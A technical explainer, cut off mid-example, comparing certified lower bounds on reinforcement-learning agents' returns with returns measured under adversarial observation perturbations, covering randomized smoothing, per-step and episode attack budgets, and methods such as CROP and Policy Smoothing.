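# Certified reward bounds and observed worst-case returns in reinforcement learning

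## What is being compared, and what can the difference show?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. Researchers call the program the agent and whatever it acts on the environment, which could be a video game, a simulated cart with a pole to balance, or a road. At each time step, the agent receives an observation of the environment's current state, chooses an action and collects a numerical reward. The environment then moves to its next state, often partly by chance. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy. It is usually a neural network, and someone can completely change a neural network's output by making a very small, carefully chosen change to its input.

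An episode is a run from start to finish, and its length in steps is the horizon, H. A policy's return is the total reward it collects in an episode. Some authors discount the return, multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ, with γ below 1, so that later rewards count for less. In the Atari game Pong, where play ends when one side has scored 21 points, the undiscounted return runs from −21 to +21. The value of a state, V(s), is the policy's expected return from that state onward. Many agents choose their actions with a Q-function, Q(s, a), which is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and plays as well as possible afterwards. A deep Q-network is a neural network that approximates this function, and its policy takes the action with the highest Q-value.

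One way to assess a policy when someone tampers with its observations is to run a particular attack and record the attacked return, which is the return the policy collects during the attack. Another is to prove a certified bound, a value that the return does not fall below under any attack of a stated size. The certified bound is often well below the attacked return, and the gap has more than one possible cause.

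### Attacks on what the agent sees

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2020) models these attacks formally as a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). In its example, a car plans its route from GPS coordinates. If the coordinates are wrong, the car steers as if it were somewhere else and hits a wall. The environment is in the true state s, but the attacker shows the agent another state ν(s), so the agent draws its action from π(a | ν(s)). The reward and the next state still depend on s and on the action taken. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) extends the model and keeps this rule. Attacks on the actions, or on physical parameters such as mass and friction, directly change what happens in the environment and need other models.

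An attacker of this kind does harm only through the agent's own mistaken actions, so a policy that ignores its observations is immune. Zhang and colleagues illustrated this with a toy environment of three states, in which the attacker always shows the agent the wrong state. Under this attack, the policy that is otherwise optimal earns no reward, while a policy that acts at random still earns some and loses nothing to the attack. A policy that ignores its observations could even play well in a fully deterministic game, by memorising a winning sequence of moves. For this reason, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, ran their Atari games with random "stickiness" in the agent's actions.

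If an attacker could show the agent anything, the problem would be trivial, so every certificate and every attack experiment comes with a limit on how far the attacker can change the observation.

### Norms and budgets

An observation is a list of numbers, such as pixel brightnesses or the position and speed of a cart, and a perturbation δ is a list of changes to those numbers. The ℓ2 norm of δ is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single change. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, give examples for images whose pixels run from 0 to 255, with the norm computed after rescaling them to the range 0 to 1. A perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1.0 can change one pixel by 255, 100 pixels by 25 each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 each. The ℓ∞ norms of these perturbations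 are 1.0, about 0.1 and about 0.03.

For a list of d numbers, the ℓ2 norm is at least as large as the ℓ∞ norm and at most √d times as large. The distinction matters because the two halves of the literature tend to use different norms. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) treats an ℓ∞ limit on each observation as the standard assumption, whereas certificates based on Gaussian noise are most naturally stated in ℓ2.

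The limit can apply to each step or to the whole episode. Under a per-step budget ε, the attacker may change every observation by up to ε. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certify policies against this attacker in the ℓ2 norm. Kumar and colleagues use an episode budget B instead, which limits all the perturbations together:

√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δ_H‖²) ≤ B

The attacker may divide B among the steps in any way. In Pong, for example, it can save B for when the ball is close to the paddle. The attacker is also adaptive, so each perturbation may depend on all the states, observations and actions so far.

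If each perturbation has ℓ2 length at most ε, the squared lengths over H steps sum to at most Hε², so the per-step budget fits inside an episode budget of ε√H. With ε = 0.1 and 100 steps, an episode budget of 1.0 covers everything the per-step attacker can do. It also allows a single perturbation of size 1.0 on the most important frame, ten times the per-step limit. A bound proved for B = ε√H also holds against the per-step attacker, provided the proof allows the attacker the same knowledge of the past, but a per-step bound gives no guarantee against an attacker who can concentrate all of ε√H on one frame.

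### Three quantities in a fixed order

Fix a policy, a budget, a horizon and a starting point. Each permitted attack brings the expected return down to some level, and the lowest of those levels is the true worst case. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) defines the optimal adversary for a policy as the attacker who reaches that level. Whatever the game, the following order holds:

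certified bound ≤ true worst case ≤ attacked return

The right-hand inequality holds because an experiment runs one of the permitted attacks, whose return cannot be lower than the minimum over all of them. An attacked return is therefore an upper bound on the true worst case, however strong or weak the attack. The left-hand inequality holds because the certificate's proof covers every permitted attack, including the optimal one.

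The true worst case is a definite number, and for a small environment a computer can find it. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy π and a set B(s) of states that the attacker may show in place of s, the worst-case value satisfies

V(s) = min over s̃ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | s̃) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where p gives the probability of each next state s′ and R the reward. In words, the attacker picks the false state s̃ whose resulting actions are the most damaging, counting both the immediate reward and the worst-case value of wherever the agent ends up. Starting from any guess for V and applying the right-hand side again and again leads to the correct answer. The procedure needs the transition probabilities and a table with an entry for every state, though. For a game that the agent sees as 84 × 84 grey-scale images no such table is feasible, so the middle term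 of the ordering usually stays unknown.

This is why the gap, the attacked return minus the certified bound, is hard to read. It has two parts. The attack may be weak, so that the attacked return lies above the true worst case. The proof may be loose, so that the certified bound lies below it. Take an invented policy with a return of 20 when nobody interferes, an attacked return of 14 and a certified bound of 5. The gap is 9, and each row of this table is consistent with the measurements:

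| True worst case | Due to a weak attack | Due to a loose proof |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 9 | 0 |

The three measured numbers don't distinguish between the rows, but they do show that some attack lowers the policy's return by 6 points and that no attack lowers it by more than 15. Learning how the remaining 9 points divide requires a better attack or a better proof. If a new attack pushes the return down to 8, at least 6 of the 9 points came from the weakness of the old attack. If a new proof raises the bound to 11, at least 6 points came from the looseness of the old bound. Only a gap of zero settles the matter at once, since the attack and the proof must then both be as good as possible.

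A failed search for a better attack shows much less. Cohen and colleagues point out that when a defence for an image classifier survives an attack, we learn only that this attack found no damaging perturbation. Stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked sound. Certificates can instead understate robustness, because most certification methods that work on large networks are conservative and may decline to certify even when no harmful perturbation exists. Kumar and colleagues found that their agents held up far better under attack than the certificates guaranteed, and wrote that they could not tell whether the gap came from the certificate or the attack.

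### Adding noise on purpose

Many reward certificates are based on a technique called randomized smoothing, which is easiest to follow for an image classifier. Given any classifier f and an image x, the technique adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel of x, runs f on the result, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. The smoothed classifier g outputs the class that f returns most often.

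Suppose there are two classes and f returns "cat" for a share p of the noisy copies of x, with p above one half. An attacker now shifts x by δ, which shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The old cloud and the new one overlap heavily if δ is short compared with σ, so the share of "cat" cannot collapse. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst that can happen. Among all classifiers that return "cat" with probability p on the original cloud, the one that suffers most from the shift has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and for that classifier the share falls to

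Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The answer stays "cat" as long as this share exceeds one half, that is, for every δ with an ℓ2 norm below σΦ⁻¹(p). That distance is the certified radius. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9 it comes to about 0.64. With more than two classes it becomes (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most common class and the runner-up.

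More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it obscures the image. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues correctly classified 67% of the unattacked images at σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1.0.

A smoothed policy applies the same idea to observations. Kumar and colleagues add one draw of noise to each observation before the agent acts. Wu and colleagues do the same for some of their certificates. For others, they average the Q-values over many noisy copies of the observation and choose the action with the highest average. Bounding a whole episode's reward takes more work, because an adaptive attacker can react to noise the agent drew earlier.

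### When the two numbers are comparable

The gap between a certified bound and an attacked return is meaningful only if both use the same policy, norm, budget, horizon, start states and statistic of the return. Published comparisons do not always meet these conditions, sometimes for good reasons.

The policy is the easiest item to get wrong, because smoothing produces a new policy with its own clean return. Kumar and colleagues show that in CartPole, the pole-balancing task, and in a one-round version of Pong, the smoothed agent's certified bound is higher than the return of an ordinary, undefended agent under attack. This is good evidence for smoothing as a defence, but it does not show how loose the bound is, because the two numbers belong to different agents. Measuring looseness requires attacking the smoothed agent, and such attacks are hard to design. Kumar and colleagues chose each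 perturbation by averaging over 128 noise samples, but the agent acts on a single fresh draw, so a perturbation that works on average may fail on that draw.

A longer game gives the attacker a larger episode budget. At ε = 0.1 per step, the budget is 1.0 over 100 steps and 2.0 over 400. What a bound shows also depends on the rules of the game. The one-round Pong of Kumar and colleagues ends after a single goal, typically about 100 steps in, and gives a return of 0 or 1. A certified bound of 0 is vacuous there, meaning it is no higher than the lowest return the game allows. In full Pong, where the lowest return is −21, a bound of 0 would rule out every negative expected return.

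A certificate may bound the expected return, a percentile such as the median, or the return from one particular start state. Wu and colleagues compute all three. If a policy under attack wins 60% of its rounds, with a reward of 1 for each win and 0 for each loss, its mean return is 0.6 and its median is 1. Comparing a certified mean of 0.6 with the attacked median would suggest a gap of 0.4, even though the certified and attacked means are equal. A bound for one start state is not guaranteed to hold for any other, so Wu and colleagues launched the corresponding attack from the same state they had used to compute the bound.

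Both the certified bounds and the observed returns have sampling error. Nobody can compute exactly how often a neural network gives a certain answer under noise, so certificates from smoothing rely on samples and hold only with a stated confidence. Kumar and colleagues played 10,000 episodes for each certificate and report bounds at 95% confidence. By one inequality they use, the true share of episodes below any given score then lies within about 1.4 percentage points of the observed share. The certificate must assume the unfavourable end of that range, which makes the bound slightly looser, though more sampling would reduce this effect. Their returns under attack are averages, mostly over 1,000 episodes, and have a standard error.

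Overall confidence can also fall when a certificate combines many separate estimates. Wu and colleagues certify one of their bounds by searching through the states an attacked agent might reach, with an error probability α at each, and give the overall confidence as (1 − α)ᴺ for N attackable states. With their α of 0.05, it falls below one half at fourteen such states. They argue that N is small in practice because attackers can usually perturb only a few steps, but their threat model lets the attacker perturb every step. A stricter α is an easy fix. Kumar and colleagues, who needed 200 separate estimates for CartPole, computed each at 99.975% confidence so that all of them hold together at 95%. Using the same confidence level for each estimate in Wu and colleagues' search would widen the sampling margin at each state by about two thirds.

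## How do guarantees on single actions become a bound on total reward?

An attack on observations does harm only by changing the agent's actions. One way to certify a policy is therefore to find how far the observation in each state can move before the action changes, and then how much reward the agent could lose through the action changes that remain possible. Wu and colleagues' CROP-LoAct computes a certified radius for the action in each state, and their CROP-LoRE uses those radii to bound the reward of a whole episode.

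### The certified radius of one action

CROP-LoAct applies to the smoothed policy that averages its Q-values over many noisy copies of the observation and takes the action with the highest average, Q̃. Q-values are not probabilities, so the radius formula for classifiers does not apply directly. Wu and colleagues first rescale each average to a number between 0 and 1:

q(a) = (Q̃(s, a) − V_min) / (V_max − V_min)

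Here V_min and V_max are the lowest and highest Q-values the network can produce. If a₁ is the best action and a₂ the runner-up, the certified radius is

r = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(q(a₁)) − Φ⁻¹(q(a₂))]

The proof uses the fact that, under Gaussian smoothing, moving the observation by a distance d changes σΦ⁻¹(q(a)) by at most d for every action. At worst, the attacker lowers this value by d for the best action and raises it by d for the runner-up, so the two actions cannot change places until d reaches half the difference between their values.

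Suppose σ is 0.1, the averages for the two best actions are 4 and 0, and Q-values can run from −10 to 10. The rescaled values are 0.70 and 0.50, and the radius is about 0.026. If Q-values could run from −100 to 100, the same averages would become 0.52 and 0.50, and the radius would be about 0.0025. The agent prefers a₁ by 4 points in both cases, but the radius shrinks because a network with a wider range could change its Q-values much more sharply over a short distance, and the proof has to cover that possibility.

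The agent can only estimate the averages, so the certificate has to allow for sampling error. Wu and colleagues use 10,000 noisy copies and Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample's average is likely to differ from the true mean. At their confidence level of 95%, the margin is about 0.012 of the value range. They subtract it from the best action's average and add it to the runner-up's, which reduces the radius from 0.026 to 0.023. If the rescaled values are 0.52 and 0.50, the method certifies nothing, because the best action has to lead by at least 0.024.

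A higher noise level σ scales up the radius, but it also brings the averages closer together, which reduces the radius. Wu and colleagues found that for one robustly trained agent on the Atari game Freeway, the radius peaks at about 1.6 when σ is 1.0 and falls at higher noise levels.

### Votes instead of averages

S-DQN, the agent in *Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024), scores each action by the share of noisy copies on which it has the highest Q-value. These shares are already probabilities, so the radius formula for classifiers applies directly, and the radius doesn't depend on the range of Q-values. If 90% of the copies favour one action and 10% another, the radius at σ = 0.1 is 0.128. An action that leads by a small amount on almost every copy gets a large radius from this voting method, but almost none from averaging the Q-values.

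The two rules can also choose different actions. Suppose a₁ beats a₂ by 1 point on 90% of the copies and loses by 20 points on the rest. Voting selects a₁, while averaging selects a₂, which is ahead by 1.1 points on average. A large radius means the choice is stable, but a stable choice can still be poor.

Sun and colleagues illustrate the effect of the value range with average Q-values of 3 and −3, σ = 0.1 and 100 noisy copies. The averaging radius is 0.007 if Q-values range from −10 to 10 and 0.086 if they range from −3.5 to 3.5. Much of the shortfall with the wider range comes from the small sample, since 10,000 copies would raise that radius to 0.035.

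They also object that Wu and colleagues estimate the range from a sample of games, so the radius could be too large if the true range is wider. CROP-LoAct already prevents this by clipping every Q-value to the estimated range before averaging. The guarantee is therefore sound for an agent that acts on the clipped values. An estimate that is too narrow can still make the agent play worse, because clipping may erase real differences between actions.

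In a comparison using 100 copies, the best S-DQN agent had average radii of 0.104 on Pong, 0.113 on Freeway and 0.058 on RoadRunner, another Atari game. The averaging method gave a radius of zero in seven of nine cases. This comparison favours voting for two reasons. With only 100 copies, the averaging method can't certify anything unless an action's average leads by almost a quarter of the value range. The S-DQN agents also have a denoiser, an extra network trained to remove the noise from the observation before it reaches the Q-network.

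The sample size also limits S-DQN. Even if all 100 copies agree, Sun and colleagues can certify a radius of at most about 0.116 at σ = 0.1 (used for Pong and Freeway) and 0.058 at σ = 0.05 (used for RoadRunner). Their best agent's radii are 90% to 99% of these limits, so more copies would probably give it larger radii. They consider 10,000 copies impractical, and Wu and colleagues report that that many took 2 to 9 seconds per state on their hardware.

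Both radii assume exact averages over the noise, but a real agent can only estimate those averages from a sample. If an attacker moves the observation almost as far as the radius, the two best actions may have nearly equal average scores, and the sample may rank them wrongly. The classifier of Cohen and colleagues can abstain in such cases, but an agent has to act during a game, so both methods take whichever action scores highest in the sample.

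### Bounds passed through the network

An action can also be certified without noise, by bounding the network's Q-values. If an attacker can change each number in the observation by at most ε, then each neuron in the first layer can vary only within a certain interval. Those intervals limit the neurons in the second layer, and so on up to the Q-values. For example, a neuron that computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ from inputs of 0.5 and 0.2 has a value of 0.4. If the attacker can move each input by up to 0.1, that value can change by at most 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5, so it lies between −0.1 and 0.9. The attacker cannot change the action if the lowest possible Q-value of the best action is above the highest possible Q-value of every other action.

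This certificate holds with certainty and applies to the original policy, without noise. It suits the ℓ∞ norm, which limits each number separately. The intervals are usually too wide, because the calculation assumes that all neurons in a layer can reach their extremes at once. For example, suppose two neurons always have the same value, and each has an interval from −0.1 to 0.9. If the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but the calculated interval is −1 to 1. The excess width tends to grow from layer to layer. Convex relaxation reduces it by bounding each neuron with linear functions of its inputs, which preserves part of the relationship between neurons.

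Zhang and colleagues use bounds of this kind in SA-DQN, a method for training deep Q-networks. It adds a penalty to the training objective when some permitted change to the observation could give another action a higher Q-value than the best one. After training, the bounds certify the action in individual states. The SA-DQN agents that Wu and colleagues tested had trained against changes of up to 1/255 per pixel, which is one brightness level.

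CARRL, a method by Everett, Lütjens and How, applies the bounds while the agent is playing. The true state lies within ε of what the agent observes. For each action, CARRL computes the lowest Q-value over all these possible states, and the agent takes the action whose lowest Q-value is highest. If the Q-value could be from 1 to 9 for action A and from 4 to 6 for action B, the agent chooses B.

CARRL protects against the worst consequence of one false observation, as far as the Q-network can predict it. It doesn't bound the return, because a Q-value assumes good play from the next step onward, even though the attacker will still be present. The method also needs observations that consist of only a few numbers. Wu and colleagues tested it on CartPole and Highway, a simple driving simulation, but not on Atari games.

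### When no action can change

If the environment is deterministic and the certified radius is larger than ε at every step of an episode, no attack can change the return. The attacker cannot change the first action, so the agent reaches the same second state as it would without an attack. The attacker cannot change the action there either, and so on to the end. When the environment involves chance, the radius must be larger than ε in every state the agent could reach.

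This argument fails if even one step has a smaller radius. A different action at that step may lead to states that the agent never visits without interference, and for which nobody has computed a radius. If rewards are never negative, the return is then guaranteed only to be at least the reward collected before that step. Long games almost always contain such a step. If each step independently had a 99% chance of a sufficient radius, fewer than 1% of 500-step episodes would have one at every step.

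In Pong, steps with a small radius recur. Wu and colleagues found that the radius is small while the ball flies towards the opponent, grows as the ball returns to the agent, and drops sharply once the opponent has missed. The Q-values differ clearly only when the agent's move decides whether it wins the point. So, at least in Pong, attackers can most easily change an action when the change matters least. A useful bound on the return therefore has to account for how much each changed action would reduce it.

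### Bounds from the shift in the policy

Zhang and colleagues bound this loss of reward with a general formula for policies that choose among actions at random. The formula uses the total variation distance to measure how far an attacker can shift the action probabilities. This distance is half the sum of the absolute changes. If an attacker can turn a 70% chance of going left and a 30% chance of going right into 60% and 40%, the distance is 0.1. It ranges from 0, when nothing changes, to 1, when the policy switches completely to other actions.

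Let D be the largest distance that a permitted attack can cause in any state, and R_max the largest absolute reward for one step. According to the theorem of Zhang and colleagues,

loss in expected discounted return ≤ 2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] R_max D

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out a mistake in this formula. The 1 inside the brackets should be 1/(1 − γ), which makes the constant 2R_max/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the constant rises from 19,802 to 20,000.

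A small example confirms that the original constant is too low. An agent earns 1 point per step in a good state. If it leaves, it earns −1 on that step and every later one. The agent never leaves on its own, but an attacker can make it leave with probability 0.00001 at each step. With γ = 0.99, the attack lowers the expected return by 0.1998, which exceeds the original formula's limit of 0.1980 but is within the corrected limit of 0.2000.

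The correction makes little practical difference because both constants are so large. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the discounted return lies between −100 and 100, so no policy can lose more than 200. The corrected formula reaches 200 at D = 0.01, so an attacker who can shift the action probabilities by one percentage point in a single state makes the bound vacuous, even for a perfect policy. To guarantee a loss of at most 20, D would have to be 0.001 or less.

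For a policy that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, the distance in each state is either 0 or 1. If no action can change, the formula correctly gives a loss of zero. If even one action can change, it gives a possible loss of 20,000 points, although only 200 are available.

Andam and colleagues prove a better version that replaces the largest distance with an average over the states the policy visits when nobody attacks. Discounting gives early states more weight in this average. For a deterministic policy in a deterministic environment, each step t at which the attacker can change the action adds 2R_max γᵗ/(1 − γ) to the possible loss, which is the full difference between the best and worst reward the agent could collect from that step onward. The bound therefore subtracts this full difference at the first uncertified step, as the argument in the previous section did, and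 then subtracts more for each later uncertified step.

Two other bounds in the paper use the advantage of an action, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average choice in the same state. One of them uses the advantages to estimate the direct loss from the attacker's changes and adds a penalty for the shift in the policy. The constant in the penalty is 2γA_max/(1 − γ)², where A_max is the largest absolute advantage. It is smaller than the earlier constant only if γA_max is less than R_max, a condition that fails in most games where one bad move can lose much more than a single step's reward.

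The other bound is equivalent to the corrected formula, although it doubles the penalty and subtracts a term containing the worst-case advantage. That term equals the loss, by a standard identity that Andam and colleagues list among their lemmas. The inequality is therefore "loss ≤ 2 × (corrected bound) − loss". Adding the loss to both sides and dividing by two gives the corrected bound.

All these formulas are mainly used in training, to encourage stable actions. Andam and colleagues train agents under a limit on the estimated loss of reward. To make this workable, they replace the largest possible reward with the largest one seen in recent episodes and drop the terms for changes between successive versions of the policy, so the result is no longer a guarantee. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they set the tolerated loss for one agent at 20% of its return, and the strongest attack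 they tried lowered its score by 53%. The limit applied to discounted returns and the scores are undiscounted, but the difference is still large.

### A search through every trajectory the attacker could force

The formulas give very loose bounds because they are based on the worst case for everything that follows a changed action. CROP-LoRE determines what follows by continuing the game from that point.

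Bounding total reward requires a radius for every alternative action, including the runner-up. Wu and colleagues calculate each one by replacing the runner-up's average in the radius formula with that alternative's average. An attack smaller than this radius cannot make the agent choose that action. In any state, an attacker with a per-step budget of ε can therefore leave the agent's choice unchanged or switch it only to an alternative whose radius is at most ε.

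The search arranges the possible trajectories as a tree. The root is the start state, and each state has one branch for every action the attacker could make the agent take there. The search follows each path until the game ends or reaches the horizon, then goes back to try the next one. The certified bound is the lowest total reward on any path.

The program starts with ε = 0, where there is only the trajectory without an attack. Whenever it visits a state, it places the alternatives that are still out of the attacker's reach in a priority queue, a waiting list sorted by radius. Once it has explored every trajectory for the current ε, it takes the alternative with the smallest radius from the queue. That radius is the next attack size at which anything can change. The program follows the new branch, updates the minimum and carries on. In an invented game with three steps and a return of 3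 when nobody attacks, the search might go like this:

| Per-step budget ε | What the attacker can newly change | Return on the new branch | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | Nothing | 3 (no attack) | 3 |
| 0.02 to 0.03 | The action at step 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.03 to 0.05 | The action at step 3, after a change at step 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 to 0.06 | The action at step 1 | 2 | 1 |

The bound is valid because the tree omits only actions that the attacker provably cannot cause. It covers adaptive attackers, since any strategy produces one of the trajectories in the tree. The bound may still be too low, because a certified radius is a conservative estimate, so the tree can include actions that no real attack of that size could cause.

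The program prunes the tree to keep it smaller. If rewards are never negative, it can skip the rest of any branch whose collected reward has already reached the current minimum, because continuing cannot lower that minimum. Wu and colleagues made pruning possible by changing the penalty for losing a ball to a reward of zero. The lowest possible return in the changed game is 0, so a certified bound of 0 gives no information. The program also stores results for states it has already explored. Wu and colleagues suggest using attacks to speed up the search further. If an attack has already brought the return down to 2, the program can abandon any branch as soon as its reward reaches 2.

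The noise level that gives the highest bound depends on the size of the attack. On Freeway, one SA-DQN agent has a bound of 3 at ε = 0.001 with σ = 0.005, but only 1 with much stronger noise. Small attacks need little smoothing, and strong noise makes the agent play worse. For larger attacks, more noise usually gives a higher bound, up to a point. At ε = 1.2, a different agent has a bound of 2 with σ = 0.75 but 1 with σ = 1.0. In several tests, the bound equals the attacked return over a range of attack sizes, so neither the bound nor the attack could be improved there.

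That last agent was trained with RADIAL-RL, a method by Oikarinen and colleagues that penalises an agent for its worst possible loss within ε. They also proposed two measures of worst-case reward. Both use bounds passed through the network, instead of noise, to find which actions an attacker could make the agent take in each state.

The absolute worst-case reward is the minimum total reward over all the trajectories that these actions allow. In a deterministic environment it is a true lower bound, for the same reason that CROP-LoRE's result is, and it has no sampling error. The computation it requires also grows exponentially with the number of steps.

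The greedy worst-case reward takes much less computation because it follows a single trajectory. At each step it takes the action with the lowest Q-value among those the attacker could obtain. The result is not a lower bound, because the action with the lowest Q-value may not lead to the lowest total reward under further attacks. Suppose an attacker can make the agent take either an action with a Q-value of 5 or one with a Q-value of 6. After the first, the agent is safe and collects 5 points. After the second, further attacks can reduce its reward to 0. The greedy measure follows the first action and gives 5, although the true worst case is 0.

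The greedy measure isn't always an upper bound on the true worst case either. Wide intervals may include an action that no permitted change to the observation could cause, so the resulting trajectory may be impossible. The measure is an estimate that can rank differently relative to the certified bound, the true worst case and the attacked return.

### What limits the search

The main limit is computing time. With two possible actions at every step, there are 1,024 trajectories after 10 steps and about 10⁶⁰ after 200. Certified actions greatly reduce this number because the tree branches only where an action can change, but 20 such steps on every path still produce about a million trajectories. Wu and colleagues report running times from a few hours to four or five days, and they advise against the method for games with many actions or long horizons. At 2 seconds per state, five days is enough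 for about 216,000 states, which is fewer than a tree contains if it branches in two at each of 18 steps.

Their own horizons reflect this. They search 200 steps on the Atari games, compared with 500 for their other certificates. They search only 10 steps on CartPole, where an episode can last 200, and 10 on Highway, where it can last 30. CartPole gives one point for each step that the pole stays up. Even a policy that always pushes the cart in the same direction usually keeps the pole up for about nine steps, so a high bound over 10 steps shows very little about the policy. If rewards are never negative, a bound for a short horizon also holds for the full game, but on CartPole it can certify a return of at most 10 out of 200.

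The environment must also be deterministic, or at least repeatable. The program doesn't need to know the rules of the game, but it must be able to return to an earlier state and try another action. Wu and colleagues use a version of the Atari games in which a random seed, fixed at the start of the episode, controls all chance events. The bound therefore holds for one start state and one sequence of chance events. To bound the expected return in a game of chance, the program would also need a branch for every random outcome and the probability of each.

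Finally, the joint confidence falls as the number of attackable states in the tree grows. A stricter confidence level for each state can restore it, but this widens the sampling margin. A full tree with two actions and 10 steps has 1,023 states in which the agent makes a decision. To keep the joint confidence at 95%, the margin would have to grow from 0.012 to 0.022 of the value range. The best action would then need a lead of about 0.045 instead of 0.024, so the search would have to follow more branches.

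## How can the reward of a whole episode be certified by adding noise?

CROP-LoRE's search is slow because it has to play out the consequences of every action that an attacker could change. CROP-GRE, also by Wu and colleagues, and Policy Smoothing, by Kumar and colleagues, avoid this search by certifying the episode as a whole. They allow any action to change and bound only how far an attacker can shift the distribution of returns.

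### Why some actions may change

Both methods certify the smoothed policy, which adds one fresh draw of Gaussian noise to each observation before acting. The noise makes the agent act differently from one episode to the next even when nobody attacks it. If such an agent wins 95% of its rounds of Pong, that figure already reflects the harm from the many moves it would not have made without the noise.

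If an attacker shifts the noisy observations by a small amount compared with the noise level σ, the agent could easily have received the same observations by chance. Episodes under attack then resemble ordinary noisy episodes, so the agent cannot win much less often, no matter which of its actions the attack changes. A certificate that requires every action to stay the same would fail in Pong whenever the ball flies towards the opponent, even though the agent's moves hardly matter then.

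The approach also works when the agent chooses from a continuous range of actions. In Mountain Car, a simulated car must reach its destination within 999 steps, and the agent sets its acceleration at each step. Almost any change to the observation changes the acceleration slightly, so it makes little sense to ask how far the observation can shift before the action changes. Kumar and colleagues can still certify the probability that the car arrives.

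To compute a certificate, a program plays many noisy episodes without an attacker and records the returns. It never has to go back to an earlier state, and it can be used in environments that involve chance. Kumar and colleagues report about 0.4 seconds per episode of one-round Pong and 4 to 5 seconds per episode of full Pong, so their 10,000 episodes take a little over an hour for the one-round game and about half a day for the full game. The same episodes give a bound for every attack size. During play, the agent runs its network once per step, whereas CROP-LoRE's agent averages over thousands of noisy copies.

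### The two bounds of CROP-GRE

Wu and colleagues join the noise from all H steps into one vector, which has about 3.5 million entries for 84 × 84 images and 500 steps. The return is a function of this vector, and the smoothed return is the function's average over the noise. An attacker who changes each observation by at most ε moves the centre of the noise by at most ε√H. The problem has the same form as smoothing a classifier, with the noise vector in place of the image and the return in place of the class.

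Their expectation bound uses the fact that averaging over Gaussian noise removes sharp jumps. However abruptly the return reacts to a single observation, its average can change only gradually as the centre of the noise moves. If J_min and J_max are the lowest and highest returns the game allows, then

mean return under attack ≥ mean noisy return − (J_max − J_min) · √(2/π) · ε√H/σ

The constant √(2/π) is about 0.80, so the bound drops by 80% of the reward range when ε√H equals σ. Once ε√H reaches 1.25σ, the bound is vacuous even for a perfect policy. With σ = 0.1 and 500 steps, that happens at ε = 0.0056.

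Wu and colleagues take J_min and J_max from the game's specifications, which makes the bound even looser. For Pong, 80% of the range is 34 points, but an episode of 500 steps has time for only about six points, because a point takes about 80 steps in their recordings. They also use Hoeffding's inequality again to subtract a margin for sampling error. With 10,000 episodes, this margin is 1.2% of the range.

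The constant is also twice as large as it needs to be. The proof bounds the slope of the smoothed return as if the return could contribute its full range on both sides of the Gaussian. The smoothed return is steepest when the return is J_max on one side and J_min on the other, which gives a slope of (J_max − J_min)/(σ√(2π)). With this slope, the loss at ε√H = σ would be 40% of the range. Wu and colleagues describe the bound as "too loose to have any practical usage" and recommend their percentile bound instead.

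The percentile bound does not depend on the reward range. To certify the p-th percentile of the return under attack, CROP-GRE takes a lower percentile, p′, of the returns without an attack:

p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ)

For the median, p is 0.5. If ε√H equals σ, p′ is 0.159, so the certified median is the 15.9th percentile of the ordinary noisy returns. At 2σ it is the 2.3rd percentile, and at 3σ the 0.13th.

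Let y be the 15.9th percentile of the return without an attack, so that the return falls below y in at most 15.9% of episodes. A shift of total length σ can raise this probability to at most 50%, by the same overlap argument that gives a classifier its certified radius. Under attack, the agent therefore still collects at least y in at least half of all episodes, so the median return cannot be lower than y.

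In an invented game with scores from 0 to 3, an agent under noise alone scores at least 1 in 99% of episodes, at least 2 in 95% and the full 3 in 60%, so its mean is 2.54 and its median is 3. At ε√H = σ, the expectation bound is 0.15, barely above the minimum score, while the certified median is 2. The certified median falls to 1 at 2σ and 0 at 3σ. It is always a score that the agent reached in some noisy episode, but it does not limit how badly the agent does in the worse half of episodes.

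Sampling also affects the percentile bound. With 10,000 episodes, about 1,587 returns should lie below the 15.9th percentile, but the exact number varies by chance. CROP-GRE therefore uses approximately the 1,527th lowest return, which is below the true percentile with 95% confidence.

This correction also limits the size of attack that the method can certify. If p′ is too small, even the lowest of the 10,000 returns may lie above the true percentile, so none of them can serve as the bound. For the median, an exact calculation gives a limit of ε√H = 3.43σ. Running a million episodes would raise it only to 4.53σ, because the normal distribution falls so quickly in its tails.

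Wu and colleagues also state that CROP-GRE does not apply to an adaptive attacker, a limitation that running more episodes cannot remove. This is because their proof treats the noise and the perturbations as two fixed vectors added together, as though both were known before the game began.

### What an adaptive attacker changes

An invented two-move game shows the difficulty. At each step, the true observation is 0 and the agent adds noise with σ = 1. It moves right if the noisy observation is positive and left if it is negative. It wins if it moves once in each direction. Without an attack, it wins half of its games.

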